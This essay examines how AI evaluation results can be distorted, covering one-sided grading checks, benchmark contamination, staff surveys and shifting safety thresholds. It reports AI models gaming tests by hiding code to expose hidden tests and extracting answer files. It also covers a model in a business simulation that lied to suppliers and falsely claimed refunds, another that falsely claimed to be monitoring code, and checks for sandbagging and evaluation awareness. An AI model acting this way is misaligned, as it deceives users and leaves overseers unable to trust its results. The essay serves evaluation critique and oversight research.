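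Anthropic used Opus 4.6 extensively, under time pressure, to find and fix faults in the software that was evaluating it and to analyse the results. The company acknowledged that a model with harmful aims of its own could use this role to influence the measurements. It considered the risk small because it had found no evidence of such aims in Opus 4.6, though that finding was based partly on the same round of testing.

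### Checking only one side

A developer can distort a score even if every correction it makes is right. Suppose a capability test has 200 items and a threshold of 116 correct answers (58%), and the grader credits a model with 124 (62%). If a tenth of all gradings are wrong and the errors are spread evenly, about 12 of the 124 credited answers should have been failed, and about 8 of the 76 failed answers should have been credited.

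| Answers the developer checks | Corrected number of successes | Score | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 124 | 62% | Above the threshold |
| Only the credited answers | 124 − 12 = 112 | 56% | Below the threshold |
| Only the failed answers | 124 + 8 = 132 | 66% | Above the threshold |
| Every answer | 124 − 12 + 8 = 120 | 60% | Above the threshold |

If the developer checks only the credited answers, the model ends up below the threshold. A reviewer of the 12 corrections would approve them all, because they are all right, and would miss the mistake, which is in the 8 answers that nobody checked.

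If a test has N items and the grader credits C of them, but grades a share e of both the credited and the failed answers wrongly, then checking only the credited answers gives C(1 − e) successes. Checking every answer gives C(1 − e) + (N − C)e. The difference, (N − C)e, is the number of successes the grader marked as failures, and checking the credited answers more carefully doesn't reduce it.

The result also depends on whether the developer deletes the faulty items or regrades them. If it deletes the 12 wrongly credited items instead of marking them as failures, the model has 112 successes out of 188, or just under 60%, and stays above the threshold. A developer should therefore choose between deleting and regrading before it knows which one changes the outcome. If it can't check all 200 answers, it can check a random sample of the credited answers and another of the uncredited ones, then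 use the error rates to adjust the total.

On a behaviour test, one-sided checking can result from how staff divide their time. Violations are usually rare, so staff can reread every transcript that the grader marked as a violation and clear those it misjudged. They are less likely to reread thousands of passes for violations it missed. If they recheck only the marked violations, their corrections can lower the failure rate but not raise it.

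A real one-sided sample comes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from open-source projects. The model is given a problem description and the existing code, and hidden tests check whether its fix works. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (23 February 2026) reports an audit of 138 of these problems, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault they reported.

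At least 59.4% of the 138 problems had serious faults. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests accepted only a particular way of writing the solution. One test, for instance, required a function called "get_annotation", a name that was not in the problem description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features the description had left out, and 5.1% had other faults.

A sample of failures is good for finding tests that reject correct solutions but poor for finding tests that accept incomplete ones, because those are more likely to be among the 362 problems that o3 solved consistently. The 59.4% figure therefore can't be applied to the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16.4% of the 500, and the audit gives no error rate for problems outside the sample.

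Even so, the audit supported OpenAI's conclusion. OpenAI used it to retire SWE-bench Verified, a capability benchmark, and did not claim that a model had fallen below a safety threshold. If a model could solve none of the 82 flawed problems, it could score at most about 84%. The best published scores had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so flaws in the test may have caused some of the apparent slowdown. OpenAI also looked for contamination, which would make scores too high, so its case against the benchmark was less one-sided than its sample of problems.

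OpenAI at first recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement, but then audited that one too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes this more balanced audit, which aimed to confirm both that failures reflected real limits of the model and that successes were complete solutions. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks, and five engineers reviewed each flagged task. For 9.4% of all tasks, the fault the engineers chose most often was a test that checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. An audit limited to failures would have missed many of these. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

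When OpenAI introduced SWE-bench Verified in 2024, it said that evaluations needed careful examination because they could underestimate or overestimate a model's performance in important areas of risk. Developers should therefore be willing to declare a result unreliable even when it helps them. Anthropic did this with one of its tests of Opus 4.6, which measured whether a model could take harmful actions so rarely that they would go unnoticed before release. Staff found that they had clearly failed to draw out the model's full ability, by enough to undermine their confidence in the result. They had no other test of this ability ready, so the question stayed open.

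### Answers seen in training

Contamination can be hard for outsiders to prove because developers rarely let anyone else search their training data, but a model's answers can provide evidence. OpenAI first became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. One task required a parameter called "edit_only", which the problem description didn't explicitly ask for. The model recalled in its reasoning that a later version of the software had introduced this parameter.

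OpenAI then had GPT-5 prompt three models (GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview) over 15 turns for each problem, varying its approach to find out what they had memorized. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. GPT-5 had been given the answers and could have revealed them in its prompts, so a separate AI judge checked the strongest cases for leaks.

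This is good evidence that the models had seen some of the answers, but it doesn't show how much this affected their scores, because a model may remember an answer it could have worked out anyway. To measure the effect, a developer would have to compare the model's score with its score on new questions of the same kind and difficulty. When Opus 4.6 scored 99.79% on a 2025 mathematics competition, Anthropic took the more modest step of publishing the score with a warning that contamination might have inflated it.

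To discount a high score on a test of dangerous knowledge, a developer would need stronger evidence than the fact that the questions were online. Even proof of contamination might not be enough, because a model that has memorised how to solve a virology problem can pass that knowledge on to a user. Contamination matters most on tests of reasoning, because it weakens the inference that the model could solve problems it hasn't seen.

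Readers depend on developers to disclose contamination. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, compared system cards from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. It found that Anthropic had stopped disclosing some details about contaminated training data, though it still disclosed more about contamination than the other two companies. If a developer reports contamination only when a high score is inconvenient, readers can't tell how often it ignores contamination in scores it likes.

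### When the model cheats

METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June to estimate its 50% time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic software. In some runs, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. On another task, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

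| How cheating runs count | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (the standard rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all (runs discarded) | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Estimate lies far beyond the test's reliable range |

Each way of treating the cheating runs has a flaw. Counting them as failures can make the estimate too low, because the model may also have been able to solve the tasks honestly. Counting them as successes credits the model with tasks it never did. Discarding them left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that reveal most about the model's limits, which is why the middle estimate has such a wide interval.

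METR published all three figures because the estimate depended so heavily on how it detected and treated cheating, and it did not consider any of them a robust measurement. If it had published only the first, 11.3 hours, the result would have looked ordinary. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 11.3 hours is roughly on par with Claude Opus 4.6, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. METR's standard rule gave the lowest estimate, which is also the most convenient one for a developer. But METR had not chosen that rule specifically for this model, and it also published the estimates that the alternatives gave.

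METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores and on the long-term trend in AI abilities. The conclusion is plausible, but OpenAI supplied those scores and had the right to review METR's post before publication. METR added that the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats. A developer could therefore change the estimate considerably by rewording a task, even without changing how cheating is counted.

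A test's users can also drop it entirely. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' past code changes. That is reasonable for a public ranking, which can use another benchmark. But a developer that drops a dangerous-capability test because its model cheated loses whatever it would have learned from the runs without cheating.

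The BrowseComp corrections for Opus 4.6 suggest that rerunning the flagged questions is a better way to treat cheating, at least when the leak is easy to block. Anthropic marked three flagged answers wrong in the single-agent version, but in the multi-agent version it reran 11 flagged questions with the leaks blocked, and eight of the answers were still correct.

Each rule is defensible. Marking a solution wrong is simple and gives the model no credit for an answer it reached by an unintended route. Rerunning the problem without the leak comes closer to measuring what the model can do. The eight correct answers suggest how much marking solutions wrong can understate a model's ability. On a dangerous-capability test, that understatement would favour release, so a rerun would be more cautious.

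Using both rules for the same benchmark is harder to defend, because it makes the two versions' scores less comparable. After the corrections, the multi-agent version led by 2.8 points, but it would have led by about 2.2 under the single-agent rule. Anthropic gives no reason in the changelog for treating the two versions differently. It also marked flagged answers wrong on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, so the multi-agent rerun looks like the exception. Both corrections lowered scores that Anthropic wanted to be high. But if the model had been close to a safety threshold, the choice of rule could have determined whether the model crossed it.

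### When the model recognises the test

Apollo Research, an outside evaluator that tests models for deception and other harmful behaviour, gave no formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because of the model's evaluation awareness. Apollo received early versions of the model on 24 and 26 January 2026. It found no egregious misbehaviour in preliminary tests, but the model often remarked that it might be in a test. Apollo decided that it couldn't learn much about the model's real tendencies without substantial further experiments, which would have taken significant time. In a summary co-written with Apollo, Anthropic told readers not to treat the testing as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

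Anthropic reported this fairly. It could have presented the absence of egregious misbehaviour as a clean result from an independent tester, and many readers would have accepted that.

The UK AI Security Institute faced the same problem but chose to report its finding with a warning. In three working days of testing, an early version of the model never sabotaged AI safety research in the institute's scenarios, though the institute cautioned that evaluation awareness complicated this result. The model mentioned being tested in only 2.3% of interactions, compared with 11.0% for Claude Opus 4.5. But when the institute showed it two conversations and asked which was a test, it was right 80% of the time, compared with 72% for Opus 4.5. A model's failure to mention a test is therefore weak evidence that it didn't recognise one. The institute's approach gives readers more information than Apollo's,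 provided they read the warning.

A simple calculation suggests that good and bad results from a test the model recognised should be discounted by different amounts. Suppose a safe model misbehaves in 2% of tests, whether or not it recognises them. An unsafe model misbehaves in 40% of the tests it mistakes for real use, but only 5% of those it recognises.

In this example, if the model mistakes the test for a real situation, misbehaviour is 20 times as likely to come from the unsafe model as from the safe one, and good behaviour is about 1.6 times as likely to come from the safe one. If the model recognises the test, these ratios fall to 2.5 and 1.03, so misbehaviour is still some evidence that the model is unsafe, but good behaviour is almost no evidence that it is safe.

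The best argument for discounting a bad result is that a safe model may treat an obviously invented scenario as a game and misbehave because nothing is at stake. This could happen, but a developer would have to show that it did, for instance by making the scenario more realistic and finding that the misbehaviour stopped.

Anthropic ran a related experiment on Opus 4.6. Researchers compared the model's internal activity on pairs of prompts, such as one about an AI undergoing testing and one about an AI in an ordinary conversation, and suppressed the patterns that distinguished the prompts in each pair. Suppressing one pattern moderately increased misbehaviour in Anthropic's automated audits, mainly because the model cooperated more with harmful requests and instructions. Suppressing the others had much smaller effects. In separate tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for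 a crime, misbehaviour stayed near zero.

Awareness may therefore have made Opus 4.6 look slightly safer than it is. Anthropic's other explanation is that suspecting a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would also suspect tests in real use. The suppression was also incomplete. In the blackmail test, the model's internal activity still often showed signs of awareness when its words did not. None of these findings would justify dismissing a bad result from Opus 4.6 on the grounds that the model knew it was being tested.

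Andon Labs ran Opus 4.6 in Vending-Bench 2, a highly artificial business simulation, and found that the model fixed prices with competitors, lied to suppliers and told customers that it had refunded them when it hadn't. The instructions had told the model to do what it takes to maximise profits. Anthropic reported the behaviour and gave the instructions as a possible reason to discount it, but said that it wasn't certain how much they had contributed. It also advised developers to be careful with instructions of that kind.

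METR also treated good and bad behaviour differently in its assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol. It counted the model's open cheating and concealment of misbehaviour as real findings, even though the model often reasoned about the test environment. It was partly reassured because OpenAI had detected and shared such incidents. METR said it could become more concerned if a future model misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection.

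On a capability test, the worry is sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly to avoid scrutiny or restrictions. Knowing that it is being tested can't enable a model to solve a problem that is beyond it, so this awareness casts doubt on low scores but not on honest high ones. Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.5 look for signs of sandbagging in 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests of Opus 4.6, and researchers reviewed the suspicious ones and found no explicit cases. In another experiment, however, Sonnet 4.5 graded transcripts more leniently when researchers said that Claude had written them, which is a weakness of this check.

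Anthropic also compared snapshots from different points in training, since a sudden drop in a score might be a sign of sandbagging. It found a clear drop on eight of around 200 tasks. It could explain six of the drops, attributing three to refusals that disappeared in a version of the model without safety training. It had no clear explanation for the other two, both on weapons-related tasks, though a cursory investigation suggested harmless variation. Anthropic acknowledged that subtle sandbagging could escape such checks. Still, it was right to question low scores that would otherwise have made release easier.

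### When the test becomes too easy

The questions in a saturated test may be sound. A high score still shows that a model can do what the questions require, so saturation is no reason to set aside a score that crosses a threshold. But the test can no longer show how much further the model's ability goes, or whether the next model is more dangerous.

Anthropic said that Opus 4.6 had saturated all its cybersecurity evaluations. The model solved close to 100% of the Cybench tasks with 30 attempts at each, and scored 66% on CyberGym with a single attempt. The CyberGym score appears to leave room for improvement, but staff had also seen the model do things that these tests don't measure, which strengthened Anthropic's case. In response, the company planned harder tests and closer monitoring. For AI research ability, where the model had roughly reached the benchmark thresholds, Anthropic relied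 partly on a staff survey instead.

Saturation also limits what METR could have learned about GPT-5.6 Sol, even if the model had been honest. Only five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite are 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder. The estimates of 71 and 270 hours therefore depend heavily on extrapolation.

A near-perfect score can also come from contamination, meaning that the model has seen the answers. The model may then be less capable than its score suggests, whereas a model that has saturated the test may be more capable. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, Amin Karbasi of Cisco warned that when every model scores 95% on a benchmark, companies may be training on it. New questions could show which explanation is right, but they can be expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder version of a cybersecurity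 benchmark, based on serious, undisclosed software flaws. One such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and the competing bidders include the governments of Russia and North Korea.

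## Replacing a test score with expert judgement

When a test saturates, a developer can build a harder one or ask people who know the model what it can do. Anthropic asked people who knew the model in February 2026, when it had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company, a threshold it called AI R&D-4. Crossing that threshold would have required ASL-3 security, which Opus 4.6 already had. It would also have required a written case that identified the main risks from a model pursuing harmful aims of its own and explained how Anthropic had reduced them.

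Anthropic had built two suites of AI research tasks to rule out this ability. The table compares most of the results with the thresholds Anthropic had set.

| Task | Result for Opus 4.6 | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up low-level code | 190× at best, or 427× with an experimental scaffold | 100× |
| Speeding up the training of a small language model | 34× | 4× |
| Building a scaffold for a weaker model | 0.975 | 0.9 |
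| Training a four-legged robot in a control task | 20.96 | 12 |
| Second suite of research tasks (weighted average) | 0.612 | 0.6 |
| Forecasting a time series, hard version | Error of 5.86 | Error of 5.3 or less |
| Writing a compiler, complex tests | 65.8% | 90% |

Opus 4.6 missed only the last two. Anthropic concluded that the tests were saturated or close to it, and planned to stop using them.

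A model that fails most of these tasks can't do an entry-level researcher's job, but passing them doesn't prove that a model can, because the job involves long and ambiguous projects. Anthropic's rule for the second suite was that a score above the threshold required closer scrutiny, so turning to other evidence didn't break the rule. However, Anthropic had not decided in advance which answers from its staff would rule the ability out.

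### The survey of 16 staff

For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic relied mainly on a staff survey and qualitative impressions of the model. Anthropic had already used such a survey for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, but more depended on the answers this time. Earlier surveys had focused on the models' heaviest users, while this one also included people from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance.

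Anthropic's reasons for broadening the sample were sensible. Heavy users may have work that is unusually easy to automate, which would exaggerate what the model can do across the company. But Anthropic acknowledged that people with little experience of a model cannot judge it well. The broader sample gave lower estimates of the productivity gain from the model, although half the respondents still put it at 100% or more.

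The survey's main question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better scaffolding and tools. Eleven of the 16 respondents thought this was unlikely, which the survey defined as a chance below 50%. Three thought it was likely, and two thought the model could already do the job.

Several of those five had given inconsistent answers. Some doubted that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help, or reported very little benefit from using it themselves. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It gave the final result as 0 of 16.

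Anthropic contacted all five people whose answers pointed to higher risk, but it didn't report any follow-up with the other 11. This kind of one-sided checking can also distort a test score. Contradictory answers are a good reason to ask what someone meant, but only some of the five had contradicted themselves. Some of the other 11 may have been thinking of a harder threshold, or may have answered "unlikely" while reporting a very large gain in productivity.

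The staff's comments do support the conclusion. Opus 4.6 struggled to revise its plans when it learned something new, lost track of context in large codebases and missed consequences that the tests didn't cover. The staff still thought it had enough "raw power" for much of the work, and with some help it sometimes finished a week-long task in under a day. Anthropic separately reviewed its staff's use of the model and found many real research tasks that it had failed but that an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward.

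Anthropic described this rule-out as "more tenuous than for any previous model". It also published a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users' or developer's work, written to the standard that AI R&D-4 would have required. The model already had ASL-3 security, so the favourable finding spared Anthropic few of the immediate requirements of crossing the threshold. That weakens the suspicion that it interpreted the survey to avoid them.

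### What METR found

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examines how Anthropic used the survey in a broader argument. Anthropic's February risk report had claimed very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research in any field. METR saw the survey questions and some other unpublished material, and Anthropic had the right to veto the review's publication.

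METR considered the range of possible answers a significant problem. The lowest option, "unlikely", covered every probability from 0 to 50%. Anthropic would have reported 0 of 16 whether all 16 respondents put the chance at 40% or at 1%. A 40% chance is a serious possibility, so a company that wants to call a risk very low needs to be able to distinguish these cases.

METR also thought that the survey's wording could bias the answers. The title mentioned ASL-4, and the opening told staff that their answers would be one of the main inputs to the ASL-4 decision, which could nudge them towards answers that ruled it out. The key question was in a table about abilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months, and that label could lead staff to understate the model's abilities. METR didn't object to telling staff what the survey was for, and it rated the wording a minor issue, along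 with the small sample.

The selective follow-up was another minor issue. METR was concerned that people may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey. It had no reason to expect that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, but it had seen only summaries of the exchanges. Its finding therefore can't establish whether the exchanges were neutral or whether anyone was pushed to change an answer.

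METR also learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic said this person "was clearly answering something different". The risk report still stated that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR called this inaccurate and proposed saying instead that one participant had not directly answered and the other 15 put the chance below 50% after the follow-up.

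METR listed this as a significant issue in the first version of its review, but removed it from the updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the risk report. The system card had given the original split of 11, three and two, so its readers could see that opinions had changed, while the sentence METR objected to in the risk report gave only the final result.

Even a perfect survey would have left gaps in Anthropic's argument. METR's earlier trials of how AI affects developers' productivity had made it sceptical that people can judge such effects accurately. It especially doubted that people who hadn't used a model much could estimate the most it could achieve with better tools. Anthropic had also assumed that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields. METR thought this was likely but wanted Anthropic to argue for it explicitly.

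METR's other objection was that AI could greatly speed up research without replacing researchers. A model might write the code, run the experiments and analyse the results while people chose the direction. This danger could remain even if the staff survey ruled out full automation, so METR was uncertain whether ruling that out was enough to call the risk low.

In the end, METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because it had other evidence. Its own evaluations suggested that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research in key fields, and after months of public use there were no credible reports of the model doing so. If METR had only had the original risk report, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion.

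The months of public use suggest that Anthropic's judgement about the model was correct, but they can't justify a decision that Anthropic made before release. They also don't show that the survey was good enough to rely on, since a poor method can give the right answer. Anthropic would need a better method for a model closer to the threshold.

### Why use judgement, and how to make it harder to revise

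The best argument for expert judgement is that a saturated test no longer measures the ability in question. If Anthropic had treated every score above its rule-out thresholds as proof that Opus 4.6 could replace a researcher, it would have claimed more than the tests showed. People who work with the model every day can judge skills that a fixed set of short tasks measures poorly, such as understanding a vague request, noticing that a plan has failed and choosing well between competing priorities.

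Anthropic also pointed out that assessments of other risks already depend on experts. For biology, it had specialists probe Opus 4.6 and ran trials in which people completed tasks with and without the model. Experts also use judgement when they grade the participants' work in these trials, but a control group and a scoring guide limit that judgement more than a survey of opinions does. In one trial, 20 people with doctorates in molecular biology worked with or without the model. Anthropic had registered in advance that a result would be concerning only if the groups differed significantly and at least some participants fully succeeded.

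Expert judgement can also count against a developer. Anthropic's staff noticed cybersecurity abilities in Opus 4.6 that the company's saturated tests had missed, and a rule that allowed only test scores would have excluded that evidence.

People can revise a judgement more easily than a score. To change a score, someone has to regrade an answer, exclude a task or alter the scoring code, and an outsider can inspect the change if the developer publishes it. A respondent can change an opinion in a private conversation and give no reason that anyone else can check. The people Anthropic surveyed were also employees judging their own company's model. They may have been honest and still felt that one answer was more welcome.

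METR proposed several improvements:

- an option such as "very unlikely", for a chance below 1%, or a question that accepts any percentage
- more respondents, with a description of what access they had to the model and for how long
- neutral wording that doesn't present the survey as a way to rule something out
- other measures of AI progress, such as how efficiently algorithms use computing power and how much a company spends on different parts of AI research

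Exact percentages would help most with interpretation, because readers could tell 1% from 40%. More respondents would reduce the effect of chance but would not correct a leading question. If the 16 respondents had been a random sample of a large staff, none of the 16 disagreeing would still be compatible with about 17% of that staff disagreeing, at the 95% confidence level. Even this figure is only a rough guide, because the sample wasn't random and a share of opinions isn't the probability that a model has an ability.

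None of METR's proposals would by itself prevent selective follow-up. To prevent it, Anthropic could ask every respondent the same clarifying questions and publish their answers from before and after those questions. It could also decide in advance what it would do if a quarter of respondents thought the model met the threshold. Even a quarter would be substantial evidence of a risk if those respondents knew the model well.

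### From a survey to one official's judgement

Anthropic surveyed 18 people about its next major model, Claude Mythos Preview. One thought the model was already a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four others gave it a 50% chance of becoming one with three months of work on scaffolding. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents, as the numbers for the previous model had, but this time it published the answers without a follow-up.

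That is an improvement, because readers see what people first answered. Still, Anthropic told readers to expect a correction in one direction, based on a follow-up that could only have produced a correction in that direction. The initial answers were also similar for the two models. Five of 16 people answered "likely" or higher for Opus 4.6, and five of 18 answered 50% or more for Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview was much more capable, so the question may not distinguish well between models, although the samples are too small to be sure.

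Anthropic described the answers as consistent with Mythos Preview not being a drop-in replacement. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos The System Card*, objected that this was the wrong question. His question, as corrected by a commenter on his post, was whether the answers were inconsistent with the model being a drop-in replacement, and he thought they were not. The objection is sound, because a developer that wants to rule out a danger needs evidence against it, and a result that fits both possibilities can't rule out either.

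The survey mattered less this time because Anthropic had revised its threshold. A model would now cross it if it could replace the company's whole research staff at a competitive cost, or dramatically speed up AI progress, for instance by doubling the pace. The main reason Anthropic gave for ruling this out was that the model didn't seem close to replacing its researchers, especially senior ones. The Responsible Scaling Officer made this qualitative judgement based on conversations with employees and observations of their work. Anthropic considered the judgement well informed but admitted that it was "inherently difficult to make its basis legible".

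Anthropic illustrated the judgement with examples of the model's failures. In one, Mythos Preview had finished optimising a program but ran about 160 more experiments, most of which reran identical code to get a faster time, and it recorded a lucky measurement as a new best. A developer does the same when it keeps the best of many test runs. The example is good evidence of poor scientific judgement, but Anthropic found its examples by searching reports of problems, so they don't show how often the model fails or how often it does a researcher's work well.

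Anthropic also began combining many benchmarks into one score to measure how quickly its models were improving. The recent pace was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the earlier pace, depending on where the company divided the two periods. If progress hadn't accelerated, the company could have been reasonably confident that AI wasn't speeding up its research, but because it had, the company had to decide whether AI was the cause.

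Anthropic concluded that AI was not responsible for the main advances. The people who made them said in interviews that AI had given them little help, and the models they used at the time were less capable than Mythos Preview. Staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI, but Anthropic calculated that this would less than double overall progress, partly because testing new ideas also takes computing power. The interviews were Anthropic's most direct evidence but also the hardest to substantiate in public, though it gave outside reviewers more detail.

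Another argument had the same weakness as the Opus 4.6 survey. Early on, some staff claimed that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions by itself. Anthropic investigated each claim and found that the contribution was real but smaller than it had seemed, or of a different kind. It acknowledged that checking only positive claims introduced some selection bias, because it might have missed contributions that nobody had claimed. Anthropic held its overall conclusion with less confidence than for any earlier model.

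Anthropic discovered that a bug had given some models a smaller context window (the amount of text a model can consider at once) than they could use. It reran the research tests on Opus 4.6 and published updated scores, but these did not affect its earlier decision. Readers could check the correction but not the judgement that had replaced the scores.

### The exemption for Opus 4.8

Anthropic didn't run a new staff survey for Claude Opus 4.8. The model's combined benchmark score fell between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, so Anthropic carried over its conclusions about Mythos Preview and added examples of Opus 4.8's own failures. In one, the model repeatedly claimed to be monitoring proposed code changes when it wasn't. Anthropic had done something similar with Opus 4.7's survey. The long survey published with that model was about Mythos Preview, as Zvi pointed out in *Opus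 4.7 Part 1*.

Anthropic used the same reasoning to limit the biological and chemical tests of Opus 4.8. Mythos Preview had been through the full set without crossing the threshold for novel weapons, and Opus 4.8 seemed no more capable, so Anthropic ran only the automated tests and skipped the expert probing and the trials with human participants.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview | Anthropic's explanation |
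|---|---|---|---|
| Designing DNA fragments that work and evade screening | 7 of 10 pathogens | 0 of 10 | The grader wrongly penalised Mythos Preview's approach |
| Predicting how well RNA sequences function, all sequences | 0.786 | 0.768 | The ranking of the best sequences matters more in practice |
| The same prediction, top 5% of sequences (added measure) | −0.029 | 0.214 | Opus 4.8 does worse on the more realistic measure |

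The first explanation points to a specific fault in the grader, but Anthropic gave no corrected score to show how much the fault mattered. It noted that it doesn't use this test to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. The second explanation makes scientific sense, because a laboratory would develop only the most promising sequences. Anthropic also published both measures and kept applying its original benchmark to the old one. But it added the new measure to explain a result that didn't fit its conclusion, so the measure will be more convincing if Anthropic keeps using it even when the results are unwelcome.

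There is a reasonable case for the exemption. Human trials are slow and expensive, and repeating them on a weaker model may reveal little. On nine general tests in the life sciences, Opus 4.8 beat Mythos Preview once, tied once and did worse seven times. Early results from new tests also made Anthropic more confident that its existing models were below the threshold.

But a model can be weaker overall and still be stronger at something dangerous. The exemption is justified only if Opus 4.8 is no more capable in any respect that matters to the threshold, and the two exceptions in the table are a reason not to assume this. Anthropic's case depends on explaining those exceptions correctly. Human trials would have provided independent evidence, but the company had decided from the comparison that it didn't need them.

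The reasoning also fit poorly with the Opus 4.6 assessment, in which Anthropic had found that its automated tests for the most serious biological risks were largely saturated, and it relied mainly on experts and human trials instead. For Opus 4.8, it treated automated tests as enough to show that human trials were unnecessary. Newer, less saturated tests partly address this objection, but they cover only some of the skills that a weapons programme needs.

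The exemption for AI research was less well supported, because it relied on a judgement about Mythos Preview that Anthropic had held with unusually low confidence. The benchmark comparison was also uncertain, because few tests were hard enough to measure Mythos Preview precisely. If Anthropic was wrong about Mythos Preview, applying the same conclusion to the slightly weaker Opus 4.8 would repeat the mistake. Anthropic had also restricted Mythos Preview to selected partners but opened Opus 4.8 to general use, so more people would be able to use any dangerous ability that Anthropic had missed.

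Anthropic continued to compare new models with earlier ones. In June 2026, it said Claude Sonnet 5 did not advance beyond its more capable models. In July, it again concluded that a new model, Claude Opus 5, wasn't close to replacing its researchers, although the model's AI research abilities were comparable to those of the more powerful Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could make these comparisons more reliable by stating in advance which differences would trigger a full assessment, including a higher score on a single dangerous task.

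## Changing the threshold or the rule attached to it

A developer can avoid the consequence of a test score without altering the test or the score, by changing the rule that links the score to the consequence. It can rewrite the threshold, read the rule narrowly, treat the model as outside the rule's scope or stop tracking the risk. The published score stays accurate, so a reader who checks only the score will miss the change.

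A change can be prospective, applying only to models the developer hasn't yet tested, or retroactive, applying to a model whose result it already knows. The timing matters because a developer that knows the result can choose a change to fit it. Suppose a framework requires stronger safeguards at a score of 58%, and a model scores 62%. If the developer then raises the threshold to 65%, the framework no longer requires those safeguards for the model. If it had raised the threshold a year earlier, 65% might still have been a bad choice, but the developer couldn't have chosen it to fit this model's score. A developer that always moves the threshold above the latest score will never have to add safeguards, and the test will no longer affect its decisions.

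Publication dates are only a rough guide to what a developer knew, because developers test snapshots throughout training and can also see the trend in results. OpenAI reported in its *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* that the model fell short of the company's High threshold for cybersecurity, but that it expected models to cross that threshold in the near future. A company in that position can change a rule before any model has triggered it and still have a good idea of the next result.

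### xAI's limit on dishonesty

The best-documented case comes from xAI, the developer of the Grok models. Its Risk Management Framework, published on 20 August (xAI, 2025), required a model to have a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK, a benchmark of 1,000 questions, before release.

MASK compares a model's answers about the same fact in two settings. The first gives the model a reason to lie, and the second is neutral, to find out what the model believes. An answer counts as a lie if it contradicts a belief the model holds consistently. In an example from AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* (2025), the model plays a marketing assistant at the San Diego Zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths.

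Six days after xAI published the limit, its *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reported a dishonesty rate of 71.9% for a new coding model, which xAI released anyway. xAI said the result did "not currently pose serious concerns" because it had built the model for coding agents and didn't expect wide use as a general assistant. It also noted that the model had weaker dangerous capabilities than Grok 4.

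A less capable model can do less harm by lying, so this explanation has some merit. But xAI also wrote in the card that people could use the model for general chat, and gave this as its reason for running almost all of the Grok 4 evaluations. It therefore relied on general use when choosing the tests and on narrow use when interpreting the result.

Gallagher presents the release as a plain breach. She writes for the Midas Project, a group that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies and violations of them. Her account is mostly right, but it differs from xAI's documents in two ways. She says xAI argued that the threshold didn't apply to a coding model, but xAI didn't mention the threshold in the card. She also describes the limit as absolute, but xAI had allowed in the framework's deployment section that for "a particular modality and/or type of release" the expected benefits might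 outweigh the risks that a benchmark identified.

That clause gave xAI a possible defence, but xAI didn't invoke it or compare benefits with risks. Its example of such an exception was also quite different. It involved releasing a model to trusted parties that would help cyber defenders more than attackers. The two documents came only six days apart, so xAI was probably close to finishing the coding model when it published the limit, and it could have written in an exception for such models.

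The later history of the limit is more complicated.

| Date | Model or framework | Dishonesty rate or rule |
|---|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | First full framework | Must be below 50% on MASK |
| 26 August 2025 | Grok Code Fast 1 | 71.9% |
| 17 November 2025 | Grok 4.1 | 49% with reasoning, 46% without |
| 30 December 2025 | Revised framework | Same limit |
| 7 April 2026 | Grok 4.20 | 27% on a modified version of MASK |
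| 30 June 2026 | New framework | No numerical limit |
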